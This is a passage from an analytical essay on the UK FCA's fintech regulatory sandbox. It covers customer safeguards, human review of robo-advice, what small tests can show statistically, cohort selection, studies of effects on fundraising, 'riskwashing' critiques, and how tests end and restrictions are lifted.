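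The FCA chose to set customer protections case by case, so it can still use any of the other approaches for a particular test by requiring consent, ordinary rights or full compensation. For a test of a payment tool based on blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger, it suggested admitting only sophisticated customers who had consented and checking every day that payments had gone through correctly. The FCA acknowledged that customers lose out if the agreed protection proves insufficient. That risk depends largely on how well the regulator understands a new product.

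The FCA also worried that consent would distort the results. People who know they are in a test may behave differently, and cautious people may refuse to join. Suppose half of an app's customers are confident investors and half are cautious, and that 1% of the confident ones and 5% of the cautious ones misread its advice and lose money. If only the confident ones take part, the test shows a failure rate of 1%, but the rate after launch is 3%. If the volunteers are reckless, the test could instead overstate the failure rate. Full compensation creates a similar problem, because customers who cannot lose money have little reason to be careful.

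For this reason, the FCA was prepared to consider tests on customers who did not know about them, provided the safeguards were sufficient. Such tests would give more realistic evidence, but customers could not refuse the risk. A refund replaces lost money but may not make up for the consequences of losing it, such as a house purchase that falls through because a payment went missing. In Australia, by contrast, firms must tell every client that the firm has no licence and that some normal protections do not apply, so every test there has the distortion that worried the FCA. The EU's AI Act has its own rules on consent in real-world testing.

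### Moving the loss to the firm

In the first year of its sandbox, the FCA often allowed a test on the condition that the firm cover the largest losses. Several firms wanted to send money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and then into the recipient's currency. One sent pounds to South Africa this way, and every transfer arrived within an hour. But digital currencies fluctuate in value and a transfer could get lost, so in many of these tests the FCA required the firm to guarantee a full refund of any lost funds.

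Another firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the house's market value without interest. The FCA required it to hold capital beyond the usual regulatory minimum, enough to cover the loans it had promised. The number of customers is a poor measure of the sums involved here. Ten houses worth £300,000 each would commit the firm to lending up to £2.85 million, and in a falling market it might have to make all ten loans at once.

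Both safeguards determine who pays when something goes wrong, but they don't make problems less likely, and they work only while the firm has the money. The extra capital addresses that last weakness. Without it, a start-up's refund guarantee could fail when customers need it most, such as when many transfers go astray together.

### Checking automated advice

The FCA could limit the effects of software that gave automated investment or debt advice, known as robo-advice. In most tests of robo-advice, qualified advisers checked the algorithm's output. The FCA describes two designs that put this check at different points.

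In one test, an experienced adviser was present and could correct the advice before the customer received it. The firm could then use the corrections to improve the algorithm. In the other test, the firm wanted to automate the whole process. The customer filled in an online questionnaire and automatically received a report with a recommendation and an instruction not to act on it yet. An adviser then checked the report, and the customer could act after a second notice confirmed that the advice was suitable.

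In the second design, the software produces and delivers the advice, and only the effect of the advice is limited. This lets the firm test the automated process from start to finish, including whether reports reach the right people and whether customers can follow them. But customers also see bad advice, and only the instruction keeps them from acting on it. A customer who reads that a fund is about to collapse may sell that afternoon, particularly if the adviser takes three days to reply.

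A firm could make the second design safer by holding back the trade itself, as in the FCA's original robo-advice example. If the customer can trade only through the firm's platform, the platform can hold the order until an adviser releases it, so the safeguard does not depend on the customer choosing to wait. This works only for actions that have to pass through the firm, so it would not stop the customer from selling the same fund through another broker. With more capable AI systems, the firm would also have to be sure that the software could not get around the hold.

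A decision to grant autonomy therefore needs to specify what the software can do before a human reviews its output. In the first design, nothing the software does reaches a customer without review. In the second, it can send a customer a recommendation but cannot confirm it. With a hold on trades, it could also place an order that takes effect only after someone approves it. Each step shows more of how the software would perform alone, while a person can still prevent most of the harm.

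### What 1,000 customers can show

A smaller test is safer but provides less evidence about the product. Suppose 1,000 customers use an automated adviser and none receives advice that costs them serious money. The true failure rate might be zero, or the firm might have been lucky. If each customer independently has a probability *p* of a failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%, so 0.3% is the "95% upper bound" on the failure rate. At that rate, a million customers would experience about 3,000 failures.

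The bound is the highest failure rate that remains plausible after the test, and the true rate may be far lower. It is roughly three divided by the number of customers. The table applies this approximation to tests of different sizes and also shows what would happen if the true failure rate were one in 1,000.

| Customers in the test | Upper bound if none fails | Failures among a million at that bound | Expected failures in the test at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of seeing at least one |
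|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A test capped at 100 retail clients, Australia's original limit, would probably miss a defect that affects one customer in a thousand. Arizona's limit of 10,000 would almost certainly be enough to reveal it, but about ten people would be harmed. A regulator can reduce this harm by admitting customers gradually, so that the firm can pause after the first failure, which would come on average at around the thousandth customer. This works only if failures show up quickly. Pension advice may take decades to go wrong, so a pause would come much too late.

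Whether 3,000 possible failures are acceptable depends on how bad each one would be. A regulator might accept 3,000 confusing account statements but would hardly accept 3,000 lost pensions, yet a test on 1,000 people with no failures is equally strong evidence for either product. A regulator who caps the number of customers therefore also needs to judge how bad a failure could be. If it could be grave, the test may have to be much larger than anyone would want to allow.

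Human review can ease this conflict. If an adviser checks all 1,000 reports and stops the bad ones, the firm learns how often the algorithm fails without anyone losing money. But the strength of this evidence depends on how many bad reports the adviser catches. If advisers catch 80% of them, 1,000 reports with no corrections leave an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.37%, or 3,700 in a million. Review is also slow, since 1,000 reports at 20 minutes each would take one adviser about nine weeks of full-time work.

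The calculation also assumes that later customers resemble those in the test, that they use the same product and that failures come to light before the test ends. The second assumption may not hold, since about a third of the firms that tested in the FCA's first round significantly changed their business model before launching more widely. That is a sensible use of a test, but some of the evidence then concerns a product the firm no longer sells.

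### Harm that a customer cap does not contain

A cap on customers works best when each failure hurts one customer by a limited amount, but some harm falls on people who are not customers. A driverless taxi service with a hundred passengers shares the road with thousands of pedestrians, and a limit on miles, streets or speed would protect them better than a limit on passengers. In finance, a fraudster who opens an account with a new payment service counts as one customer but may use the account to take money from dozens of people. Arizona's limit on transfers per customer would reduce that damage, even though it may have been meant to protect the customer.

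The Australian rules only partly address harm to people who are not clients. An applicant must weigh the benefits of its service against any detriment to the public, and ASIC can end an exemption if the service has caused significant detriment to any person. But the exposure limits count only clients' money, and the required compensation is only for clients. Anyone else the service harmed would have to rely on the general law.

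A test with a cap on customer numbers can also miss large, rare losses. Suppose each customer has a one in 10,000 chance of losing £1 million during the test, an average loss of £100 per customer. That could easily outweigh the benefit of a cheap service, yet about 90% of tests with 1,000 customers would end without any such loss and look safe. A cap on money per customer would prevent a £1 million loss during the test, but the test would then not show how the product behaves with sums that large. Transaction limits and extra capital can make the trial safe, but the regulator needs other evidence about rare losses, such as how the software handles simulated crises.

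The hardest case is harm that appears only when many people use a product. If an automated adviser tells 1,000 customers with £5,000 each to sell the same shares, it moves £5 million, which would barely affect the price in a large market. If it tells a million such customers to sell, it moves £5 billion and could push the price down sharply, hurting its own customers and everyone else who holds the shares. Each piece of advice might still look reasonable to a human adviser checking it. The Australian review warns that stablecoins, digital tokens that aim to keep a steady value, may amplify shocks in a crisis. A small test gives little information about that risk, because a few hundred holders who all want their money back do not amount to a run.

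The FCA is right to keep tests too small to endanger the financial system, but this means that a successful test is no evidence that the product would be safe for the system at full size. Raising the cap in steps would help if the danger grows gradually and the regulator watches the whole market as well as the firm's customers. If the danger appears suddenly above a certain size, the regulator may discover it only when people outside the test are already losing money.

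## Cohorts: how firms are selected and what their results show

Regulators use "cohort" for a batch of applicants that they admit together. The term is easy to misread in a scheme modelled on clinical trials, because medical researchers use it for a group of people they follow over time, usually to compare them with another group. Admitting firms in batches helps a regulator ration its staff's time, but a batch's results do not show how the same firms would have done without the sandbox.

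The FCA's early cohorts were batches of firms admitted for one of two six-month test periods a year. For the first period it received 69 applications and accepted 24, as Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*. The 24 included HSBC, Lloyds and the charity Citizens Advice, and six of the 24 would start only with the second cohort. A global bank, a charity and a start-up testing different products have no obvious outcome in common, so comparing them would have shown very little.

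A few firms did make comparisons within their own tests. In one, a large firm and a fintech company offered a tool that looked for money customers could afford to move into savings. The FCA reports that these customers saved at a significantly higher rate than a control group of comparable customers. But they had agreed to share their account data with the fintech company, and people who agree to that may be keener to save than most. The company that sent pounds to South Africa compared its rates with those of established competitors and found its transfers 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. Both comparisons help in judging a product, but they can't show whether the sandbox itself made a difference.

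### Who gets in

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets out five conditions, which have changed little since 2017. An applicant has to show that:

- its product is within the FCA's remit and intended for the UK
- the product is genuinely innovative
- consumers would benefit from it
- the firm is ready to test
- the firm needs the FCA's support.

Together, the last two conditions, readiness and need, favor firms that can run a safe test but could not manage without help. The FCA treats it as a sign that a firm isn't ready if the firm lacks the resources for the test or cannot compensate customers properly. It treats a dedicated FCA supervisor or a large compliance staff as a sign that the firm doesn't need help.

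What counts as innovative also changes over time. Several firms in the first two cohorts tested new ways of sending money abroad. By 2025 the FCA was often rejecting payment and remittance firms because their business models were no longer new. It also often rejected personal finance tools that resembled existing products, and proposals to divide assets into digital tokens if they lacked a suitable testing plan.

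The FCA has become more selective, though not steadily. The table combines figures from its 2017 report and its *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026).

| Period | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two cohorts, 2016–17 | 146 | 50 | 34% |
| Seventh cohort, June 2021 | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After the seventh cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
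| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The later rows may understate acceptances because the FCA publishes a firm's name only when testing begins, and because some applications were still awaiting a decision. The FCA also calculated some of the figures by subtracting one published total from another. For calendar year 2025, it reports a combined 194 applications to the sandbox and its advice service, Innovation Pathways. About 95 were for the sandbox, which accepted 13%, or about 12 firms. Innovation Pathways accepted 31%.

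Applications to the sandbox nearly tripled in the year to March 2026. The FCA's *Theme 4* suggests that the rise may reflect a maturing market, with more firms ready for live testing. The acceptance figures don't obviously support that, since the FCA accepted slightly fewer firms than in the previous year. Perhaps more firms were ready to test but had products that the FCA considered ordinary.

Not every firm accepted into the sandbox goes on to run a test. Of the 50 firms accepted into the first two cohorts, 41 had tested or were testing when the FCA reported in 2017. The other nine could not, for reasons that included failing to secure agreements with the partners they needed. The consultancy Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance surveyed participants and found that many also had trouble finding customers willing to take part. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* describes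 the survey and adds that start-ups new to financial regulation struggled more with the authorization process than those that already knew it. These difficulties, as well as the FCA's admission decisions, therefore affect which firms complete a test.

### From fixed windows to continuous admission and themes

The FCA stopped admitting firms in fixed rounds, or cohorts, on 2 August 2021 (Weatherill and Lovegrove, 2021, *FCA regulatory sandbox*). Firms have since been able to apply at any time of year. The FCA explained that cohorts had been appropriate while the sandbox was itself an experiment, but that the scheme had matured. The Kalifa Review, a study of the UK fintech industry from earlier in 2021, had recommended rolling admission to make the sandbox more useful to firms (King, *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*).

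This was a clear improvement for start-ups, because a company that missed a deadline could otherwise spend months paying staff who had nothing to launch. The FCA lost little evidence through the change, because it had rarely compared the firms in a round with one another. Still, firms that test in the same months face the same economy. If one lender tests while interest rates are low and another after they have risen, a difference in missed repayments may have nothing to do with the lenders' software.

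The FCA has since brought cohorts back for particular subjects, alongside continuous admission. In November 2025 it invited applications from companies that wanted to issue stablecoins. It received 20 and chose four: Monee Financial Technologies, ReStabilise, Revolut and VVTX. Testing was to begin in the first quarter of 2026. A second themed cohort is for tools that explore how climate change could affect financial firms. The application deadline is 30 November 2026, and the FCA expects testing to start in early 2027.

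A themed cohort lets the FCA try out its own rules. The FCA had already published proposals for regulating stablecoins, and it expects the four firms' tests to help it assess those proposals before they become final. In its plans for 2026, the FCA promises more tests of this kind because cohorts help build "comparable evidence" on how policy proposals work in practice. This use of "cohort" is closer to how researchers use the word.

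The four stablecoin proposals cover payments, settlement between financial institutions and crypto trading, and the tests may differ in length. Some may use a firm's own data and involve no customers. To get comparable results, the FCA would have to ask every firm to measure the same thing, such as how long holders wait to redeem their coins for pounds. Even then, results from four firms might show that a proposed rule is unworkable, but they could not show how often stablecoin issuers fail.

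The firms in the stablecoins cohort are also testing under permissions and registrations they already hold. The sandbox gives them supervision, feedback and some influence over future rules, but apparently no new trial permission. They give the FCA evidence because they want to be heard before the rules are settled, much as Upstart shared its lending data in return for reassurance.

### What the first-year figures leave out

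In its first results, published in October 2017, the FCA reported that 75% of the firms accepted into the first cohort had successfully completed testing. About 90% of those that completed were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. Most firms that tested under restricted authorization went on to full authorization. The cohort had only 24 firms, so these percentages represent 18 firms that finished, about 16 that planned to launch and seven or eight that found investors.

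The completion rate mainly shows how well the FCA and the firms planned the tests. A firm can complete a test of a bad product. Another may stop early because customers do not want its product, which lowers the completion rate even though the firm has cheaply learned what it needed to know.

The launch figure is hard to interpret because the FCA chose firms partly for their readiness. A company that has spent months preparing an application and a test plan usually intends to launch. The sandbox may have added very little or a great deal, depending on how many equally ready firms outside it also went ahead. The figure also counts firms that were still working towards a launch, some of which may never have launched.

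A later study, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), provides a rough benchmark for investment. It found that start-ups from the first five cohorts had raised capital in about 20% of the quarters before they entered the sandbox. A firm with a 20% chance of raising money each quarter has a 49% chance of doing so at least once in nine months, so the FCA's 40% is about what we would expect if the sandbox had no effect. The benchmark may be too high for the first cohort, which included large banks with no need for start-up funding, but the 40% by itself is still weak evidence that the sandbox helped firms raise capital.

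The FCA fairly described its results from 18 firms as an early indication of success and acknowledged that it was too soon to draw robust conclusions about competition.

Rejected applicants are one possible comparison group. According to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*, an early evaluation found that around 80% of firms the FCA had accepted were still operating, compared with 57% of those it had rejected. This difference combines any effect of the sandbox with the effect of selection, because the FCA rejects firms that lack resources or a workable plan, and such firms are more likely to close whether or not they have been in a sandbox.

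### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

Two studies of the UK scheme tried to separate these effects, and they reached different conclusions.

The better known is *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. It uses data on the money that UK fintech companies raised between 2014 and 2019 to compare companies that entered the sandbox with a large group of similar ones that did not. Companies entered in different rounds, which helps to distinguish the effect of entry from events that affected the whole industry at once, such as an investment boom.

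After entering the sandbox, companies raised about 15% more capital on average, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. The effect on funding was stronger for small and young companies, and weaker where the chief executive had a background in financial law. Companies also attracted more first-time and foreign investors. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox helped by reducing the costs of regulation and giving investors information they would otherwise have lacked.

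Companies choose when to apply, which makes the sandbox's effect hard to isolate. A start-up might hire a strong team, build a promising product and then apply. If investors put in money six months later, the reason may be the team and the product rather than the sandbox. A comparison with similar companies can account for lasting differences between them, but accounting for a company that was already about to grow quickly is much harder.

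Hellmann and colleagues used a smaller sample but looked separately at which companies were admitted and what happened to them afterwards. They paired each of 46 sandbox start-ups with a fast-growing company from the same industry and founding year. The fundraising comparison used 38 pairs. The averages were as follows.

| | Similar companies outside | Sandbox companies before entry | Sandbox companies after entry |
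|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Liabilities | £0.9 million | £3.0 million | £3.5 million |
| Quarters in which the company raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |

The sandbox companies were already larger and better at raising money when they entered. They had more employees afterwards, but young companies tend to grow anyway, and no change after entry was statistically significant. Hellmann and colleagues infer that the sandbox selected strong companies more than it sped up their growth.

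With so few companies, a real benefit could have gone undetected. The main estimate is that the chance of raising capital in a given quarter fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. That is consistent with an increase of five points, which would be valuable to a small company, but not with an increase of ten points, or half of the rate before entry. Imprecision alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two studies, unless the companies in the larger one started from a much lower rate.

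Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the statistical models explain at least part of the difference. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entering the sandbox vary with a company's fixed characteristics, whereas Hellmann and colleagues used such characteristics only as controls. Both studies are consistent with sandbox companies raising more money than similar companies outside. It is still uncertain how much of the extra money was due to the sandbox, and a regulator should not plan on a 50% improvement.

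Hellmann and colleagues also looked for benefits to companies that never entered the sandbox. When a start-up joined, more new companies appeared in its industry two and three quarters later, and more companies in that industry raised money after a year. One reason could be that later firms can copy what the regulator has accepted. For example, a British crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so the next platform knew the FCA would probably accept the same approach.

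They call the evidence for these spillovers strong, which seems generous. They examined four quarters after entry and found a clear effect for new companies in one, with weaker evidence in another, and a clear effect for fundraising in one. The FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway. If the effect is real, though, it matters more than the benefit to participants, because it reaches far more companies.

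### Evidence from other countries

Comparisons across countries are harder still. The most recent survey of the evidence is *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) by Allen, a law professor who has long criticized the model. She cites a 2020 study by Goo and Heo, which reported that sandboxes helped fintech companies attract venture capital. Ahern describes that study and research by Cornelli and colleagues as evidence of a positive correlation between opening a sandbox and fintech investment inflows. But causation could run in either direction, because governments may open sandboxes when investors are already interested in local fintech companies. Governments also often introduce other incentives at the same time, which could account for some of the investment.

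Reviews that rely on regulators' experience are less encouraging. According to Ahern, the World Bank's 2020 review found that policymakers had mixed views on whether sandboxes had increased competition. A 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that sandboxes were neither necessary nor sufficient for bringing financial services to people without them. It also found that most of the regulatory questions raised in tests could have been settled without live testing.

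In 2020, the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators, invited firms to join a cohort that would test in more than one country at once. Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country it chose. Of 38 applicants, nine passed and two reached live testing. Allen notes that the network has not run another cohort.

### Picking winners and helping few firms

Allen objects that a regulator selecting firms for a sandbox ends up choosing which companies succeed. If admission helps a company attract investors, it may also hurt a competitor that the regulator turned away. Knight and Mitchell, who are more sympathetic to lighter regulation, similarly warn in *The Sandbox Paradox* that the privileges of a sandbox can be unfair to competitors outside it.

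The FCA denies that it picks winners. It publishes its criteria, and a firm that it rejects can still apply for a licence in the ordinary way. The spillovers that Hellmann and colleagues report, if real, suggest that a sandbox helps its industry. But a sandbox firm's direct competitor can still lose out while the industry attracts more start-ups and money. Their other finding, that stronger companies get in, suggests that the FCA may mostly be choosing firms that were already doing well. That would make the charge of favouritism less serious but also reduce the public benefit.

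A regulator with more suitable applicants than places could draw lots among them. This would remove most of the favouritism and create a comparison group, because the admitted and rejected firms would differ only by chance. However, the regulator could no longer choose the most informative tests, and the groups would be small. It would also have to track the rejected firms, which would have little reason to share their data unless that was a condition of entering the draw.

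Critics also object to the cost of sandboxes. A sandbox needs staff who can negotiate terms and monitor each test, and almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the 2019 report had significantly underestimated the resources required. Relatively few firms benefit. According to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, the sandbox had accepted 172 firms by the end of 2023, while Innovation Pathways had accepted 735. Allen argues that advice, which is much cheaper, may be what firms really need, and that regulators can learn about new technology by talking to start-ups without relaxing any rules.

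Cornelli and colleagues found that chief executives with a background in financial law gain less from the sandbox, which supports her argument. Part of the sandbox's value to everyone else is therefore probably help with the rules, which an advice service could provide without a live test. But some firms cannot lawfully serve a single customer without a trial permission, however much advice they receive. It would make sense to keep the sandbox for those firms and for products whose behaviour with customers is unknown, and to send the rest to the advice service. The FCA's practice is consistent with this, since it requires that firms need its support and regularly refers ordinary payment firms elsewhere.

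Allen also doubts that regulators learn as much from a sandbox as they hope. Because firms volunteer, the regulator doesn't see companies that designed their products to comply from the start, or companies that insist the rules don't apply to them, which may well be the most dangerous. After choosing and helping a company, a regulator may also start to act as its "cheerleader", which gives the regulator a reason to play down bad results and share less information with other regulators.

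Any voluntary scheme has a biased sample, because firms choose whether to apply. This bias matters less when the regulator is testing a particular product than when it is drawing conclusions about a whole industry. Themed cohorts could reduce it if the FCA sought out sceptical firms and consumer groups as well as eager applicants. The worry about cheerleading is harder to settle, because the FCA both runs the scheme and publishes its results.

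### Borrowed credibility

Investors and customers may take admission to a sandbox as a sign that a company is safe. Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call the resulting problem "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They define it as a regulator making a company's products seem less risky through activities that only superficially or narrowly resemble a real effort to assess and reduce risk. They argue that the FCA's sandbox does this for three reasons:

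1. A small test with selected customers cannot reveal what a product would do to the financial system.
2. The regulator and the company talk in private, so outsiders receive a selective account of the risks.
3. The regulator helps to shape the product and so cannot judge it independently at the end.

The first point is correct about small tests, as the example of a million customers selling the same shares shows. A small test amounts to riskwashing only if people treat its success as evidence about the whole system. The second point also has some force, since the FCA's report on the first year did not even say how many customers took part in each test. The third is only partly true of the FCA, whose sandbox team helps to design the test while its authorizations department handles the licence application. The two departments are not fully independent, but the case officer does not simply approve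 a product that he or she helped to design.

Brown and Piroska worked from public documents after the sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. They did not measure whether anyone was misled. They also overstate how much the FCA relaxes its rules by saying that it exempts firms from needing a licence, when restricted authorization is itself a licence.

Some evidence suggests that companies gain credibility from admission. Hellmann and colleagues quote a 2018 Deloitte report in which firms said that acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers. Cornelli and colleagues' finding about first-time and foreign investors fits this, since people who do not know a company have more reason to rely on a regulator's choice. Allen points out that Cornelli and colleagues did not rule out that admission simply serves as a stamp of approval.

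The FCA warns on its stablecoins cohort page that acceptance "isn't an endorsement". On the same page, it offers successful applicants "visibility" through a public list. A company can easily mention its place on that list in a presentation to investors and leave out the warning.

Whether this credibility is misleading depends on what people infer from it. The findings of Hellmann and colleagues give investors some reason to think that a sandbox company is probably stronger than its rivals, but customers have much less reason to think that its product is safer, because a company can be large, well funded and bad for its customers. The FCA could reduce the confusion by publishing what each test examined, how many customers took part and what went wrong. Companies would probably object to disclosing failures, but disclosure would make it hard for them to use the FCA's name to suggest more than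 the test had found.

### Customers after the test

These studies measure money raised, survival, size, patents and industry growth, but not how often customers come to harm after a firm leaves the sandbox. Survival is a particularly poor substitute for safety, since a company that sells bad advice can harm more customers the longer it stays open. As Allen notes, Cornelli and colleagues cautioned that their results do not show that sandboxes benefit society overall, because helping companies raise capital is only one aim alongside others such as consumer welfare and financial stability.

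The closest evidence comes from Canada, where the law professor Doug Sarro studied how provincial regulators used sandboxes for crypto trading platforms. Allen reports that the regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee platforms long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. Sarro found that regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one familiar from traditional securities markets, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to attract public attention. He documents a case in which regulators set special terms but failed to anticipate harm. His study does not establish how often customers lost money, or whether they would have lost less on platforms that had never been in a sandbox.

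A regulator could investigate this by comparing firms that left its sandbox with firms licensed by the ordinary route for the same activity in the same year. It could measure successful customer complaints, compensation paid and losses when firms closed, all per customer. Selection would still affect the comparison, because sandbox products are supposed to be less familiar and may therefore be riskier. But the comparison would measure outcomes for customers, whom the safeguards are meant to protect.

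Even a careful study in one country might be inconclusive. Suppose 5% of ordinarily licensed fintech firms seriously harm their customers within a few years. At that rate, about nine of the 172 firms that the FCA had accepted by the end of 2023 would do so. If the sandbox halved the rate, the number would fall to about four, and an ordinary statistical test would miss that improvement more often than not. Regulators in several countries would probably have to pool their records, which they could do only if they had agreed beforehand on what counts as harm.

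## Exit: how a trial ends and how restrictions are lifted

What happens to customers after a test depends partly on what the regulator and the firm agree before it starts. Exit criteria are conditions, set before the test, that the regulator uses to decide whether to lift, keep or tighten the limits. An exit plan sets out how to close the test at any time with little harm to its customers. An exit report, which the FCA calls a final report, is a written record of what the firm tested and found, and does not amount to approval.

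Suppose a start-up has an app that moves spare money from customers' current accounts into savings. The firm is allowed to serve 500 people for six months, and the main danger is that the app moves too much and leaves someone overdrawn. Under its exit plan, the firm would stop all transfers, send every balance back within five days and keep two people on to answer complaints. Its exit criteria might be that the app overdraws no more than 1% of customers and that the firm refunds every resulting bank charge within a day. Its exit report might record that the app overdrew nine customers, or 1.8%, mostly because it wrongly predicted when their rent was due.

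If the firm had written only the plan, it could close safely in any week, but nobody would have agreed whether nine overdrawn customers were too many. If it had only the criteria, it would be clear that the app had failed, but the firm might have no quick way to return people's savings. If it had only the report, the regulator would have to decide afterwards how much the nine cases mattered, when the firm had already spent its money and badly wanted to launch.

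The FCA requires an exit plan and a final report from every firm. It is much less clear whether it sets exit criteria.

### The way out of the FCA's sandbox

After the test ends, the firm writes a report on the test's aim, results and lessons. In 2017, firms had to submit this report before they left the sandbox. The FCA's current guidance asks for it within three months of the end of the test.

A firm that tested under restricted authorization must also apply for a variation of permission, which is how any authorized firm asks the FCA to change what its licence covers. If the FCA agrees, it lifts the restrictions and the firm has full authorization. An established bank that tested within its existing licence can skip this step. A firm that needed a waiver may not be able to launch, because the waived rule applies again once the waiver ends.

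The FCA has up to six months to decide on a complete application to vary a licence, the same as for a new licence. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in May 2026, would cut this to four months, according to Linklaters. At present, a firm that took three months to write its report and only then applied could wait nine months after its test ended for a decision. During that time its licence would cover only the finished test, so it would have to pay its staff without being able to grow.

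### Who judges success, and against what

Under the FCA's guidance, a firm can apply to remove the restrictions "if your test has been successful", but neither the guidance nor the FCA's report on the first year contains a pass mark. The FCA agrees outcome measures with each firm and keeps firms' proposals confidential, so it may well have agreed pass marks in private, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

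An exit criterion needs both an outcome measure and a threshold. If the measure is the share of customers whom the savings app overdraws, the firm and the regulator need to write down, before the test, what share would be too high.

In its published accounts, the FCA often names the measures but omits the thresholds and sometimes the results. Count Finance, for example, used the sandbox to test fully automated financial advice live. The FCA reports that the test covered the accuracy, reliability and compliance of the advice, but does not say how often the advice was wrong. The firm that promised to sell homes within 90 days was testing demand, customer satisfaction and whether it could meet its deadline. The FCA reported that demand exceeded expectations but did not say how many homes sold in time, which is surely what a future customer would most want to know.

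Whether a trial succeeds also depends on how success is measured. The digital currency transfers to South Africa were fast and cheap. But across tests of this kind, the FCA found that volatile currencies, uncertain transfer times, transaction fees, liquidity requirements and the availability of exchanges limited what firms could achieve. A firm could therefore report success on speed and price while still facing the main obstacle to serving a hundred times as many customers.

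Whether to remove the restrictions is a separate legal question. To remove them, the FCA must be satisfied that the firm meets the "threshold conditions" and will continue to meet them. HM Treasury describes these as minimum standards covering, for example, a firm's resources and the fitness of the people who run it. In a July 2026 House of Lords debate, a minister said that regulators must assess the firm as a whole, including its business model, governance and controls (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

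Test results can inform that assessment, but passing a test is not one of the conditions. The FCA could refuse a firm with excellent results, for instance because it has enough capital for 500 customers but not for 50,000. It could also, in principle, approve a well-funded and well-managed firm whose test went only moderately well.

The FCA could ask each firm to set its own pass thresholds before the test and publish them with the results. A single threshold for every product would make little sense, since an error rate that is tolerable in budgeting tips would be alarming in pension transfers. Firms might object that nobody can choose a sensible threshold for an unfamiliar product, because the test is meant to show how it behaves. That is a fair reason to let firms revise their thresholds, but a weaker reason not to write them down, because a firm that wants to change one after seeing the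 results then has to explain why. The regulator should also be free to refuse a firm that meets every threshold, in case the test reveals a harm that nobody thought to measure.

### How tests have ended

The FCA's report on the first year gives a partial record of how firms left the sandbox.

| Ending | First-year figure |
|---|---|
| Full authorization | Most firms that had restricted authorization |
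| Changed business model before launch | About a third of first-cohort firms that tested |
| Closure under the exit plan | One firm |
| Withdrawal or failure to start testing | Nine of the 50 firms accepted |
| Extension of the test | Not reported |
| Refusal of full authorization after the test | Not reported |

Some of these overlap, since a firm can change its business model and then get full authorization. A changed model may be the most useful result of a test, but it makes the evidence harder to use. The savings app's error rate probably still holds if the firm only raises its fee, but if the firm decides to lend money to the customers it has overdrawn, it has learned almost nothing about the loans. The FCA's guidance for applicants contains no rule on how large a change requires a new test.

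In the one reported closure, the firm ended its test because too few customers wanted the product, so it can't have had many to look after. Closing a popular product that had lost customers' money would have been a much harder test of the exit plan.

The FCA says only that the length of a test may vary with its nature and complexity, which leaves its policy on extensions unclear. Some firms could have used more time, including one that could not finish connecting its service to a range of financial institutions within the testing period. Firms can also return to the sandbox. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial and legal disclosures clearer, took part in 2022–23, and the FCA accepted it again in 2026.

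The lack of a figure for refusals is the most serious gap. If most firms with restricted authorization went on to full authorization, the rest may have been refused by the FCA, given up, or still been waiting in October 2017. Even a very low refusal rate would be hard to interpret. The FCA selects firms carefully and works with them throughout the test, so most that finish should be fit for a licence, but the rate would also be low if the final decision had become a formality.

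### From 500 customers to a million

Once the FCA has removed the restrictions, a firm can go from a few hundred customers to as many as it can attract.

Suppose the savings app empties the account of one customer in 2,000 because it misreads a rare kind of joint account. A test with 500 customers has a 78% chance of missing the defect. If the firm then signs up a million people before the first cases come to light, the app will empty about 500 accounts. If the FCA instead raised the cap to 10,000 customers and waited for results, the app would empty about five accounts, and the defect would almost certainly show up.

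Restricted authorization would suit this kind of gradual lifting, because the FCA could raise a limit from 500 to 10,000 instead of removing it. But each step needs new results, a new decision and a firm that can afford to wait. Three decisions at four months each would take a year. Automatic steps would be quicker. For example, the cap could rise on a fixed date unless the firm had reported more than an agreed number of errors. But that requires exit criteria and firms that report their errors honestly and promptly.

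There is a reasonable case for removing all the limits at once. A fully authorized firm must still follow the ordinary rules, and the FCA can restrict its licence again if something goes wrong. Most start-ups also grow slowly, so replacing the trial cap with a higher one would often make no practical difference. The argument is weakest for large firms. Some large firms in the sandbox's first year went on to offer the products they had tested to their wider customer base, which for a big bank could be millions of people.

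Lifting every restriction at once can also expose many people to something the trial never tested. If a robo-advice firm drops the human check on its advice and the cap on its customers on the same day, it starts giving unchecked advice to an unlimited number of people without having tried it on anyone. It would be safer to drop the check while the firm has only a few hundred customers, and to raise the cap once the unchecked advice has proved sound. Keeping the check as customer numbers grow would protect people even better, but it soon becomes expensive.

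### Provisional licences and the Scale-up Unit

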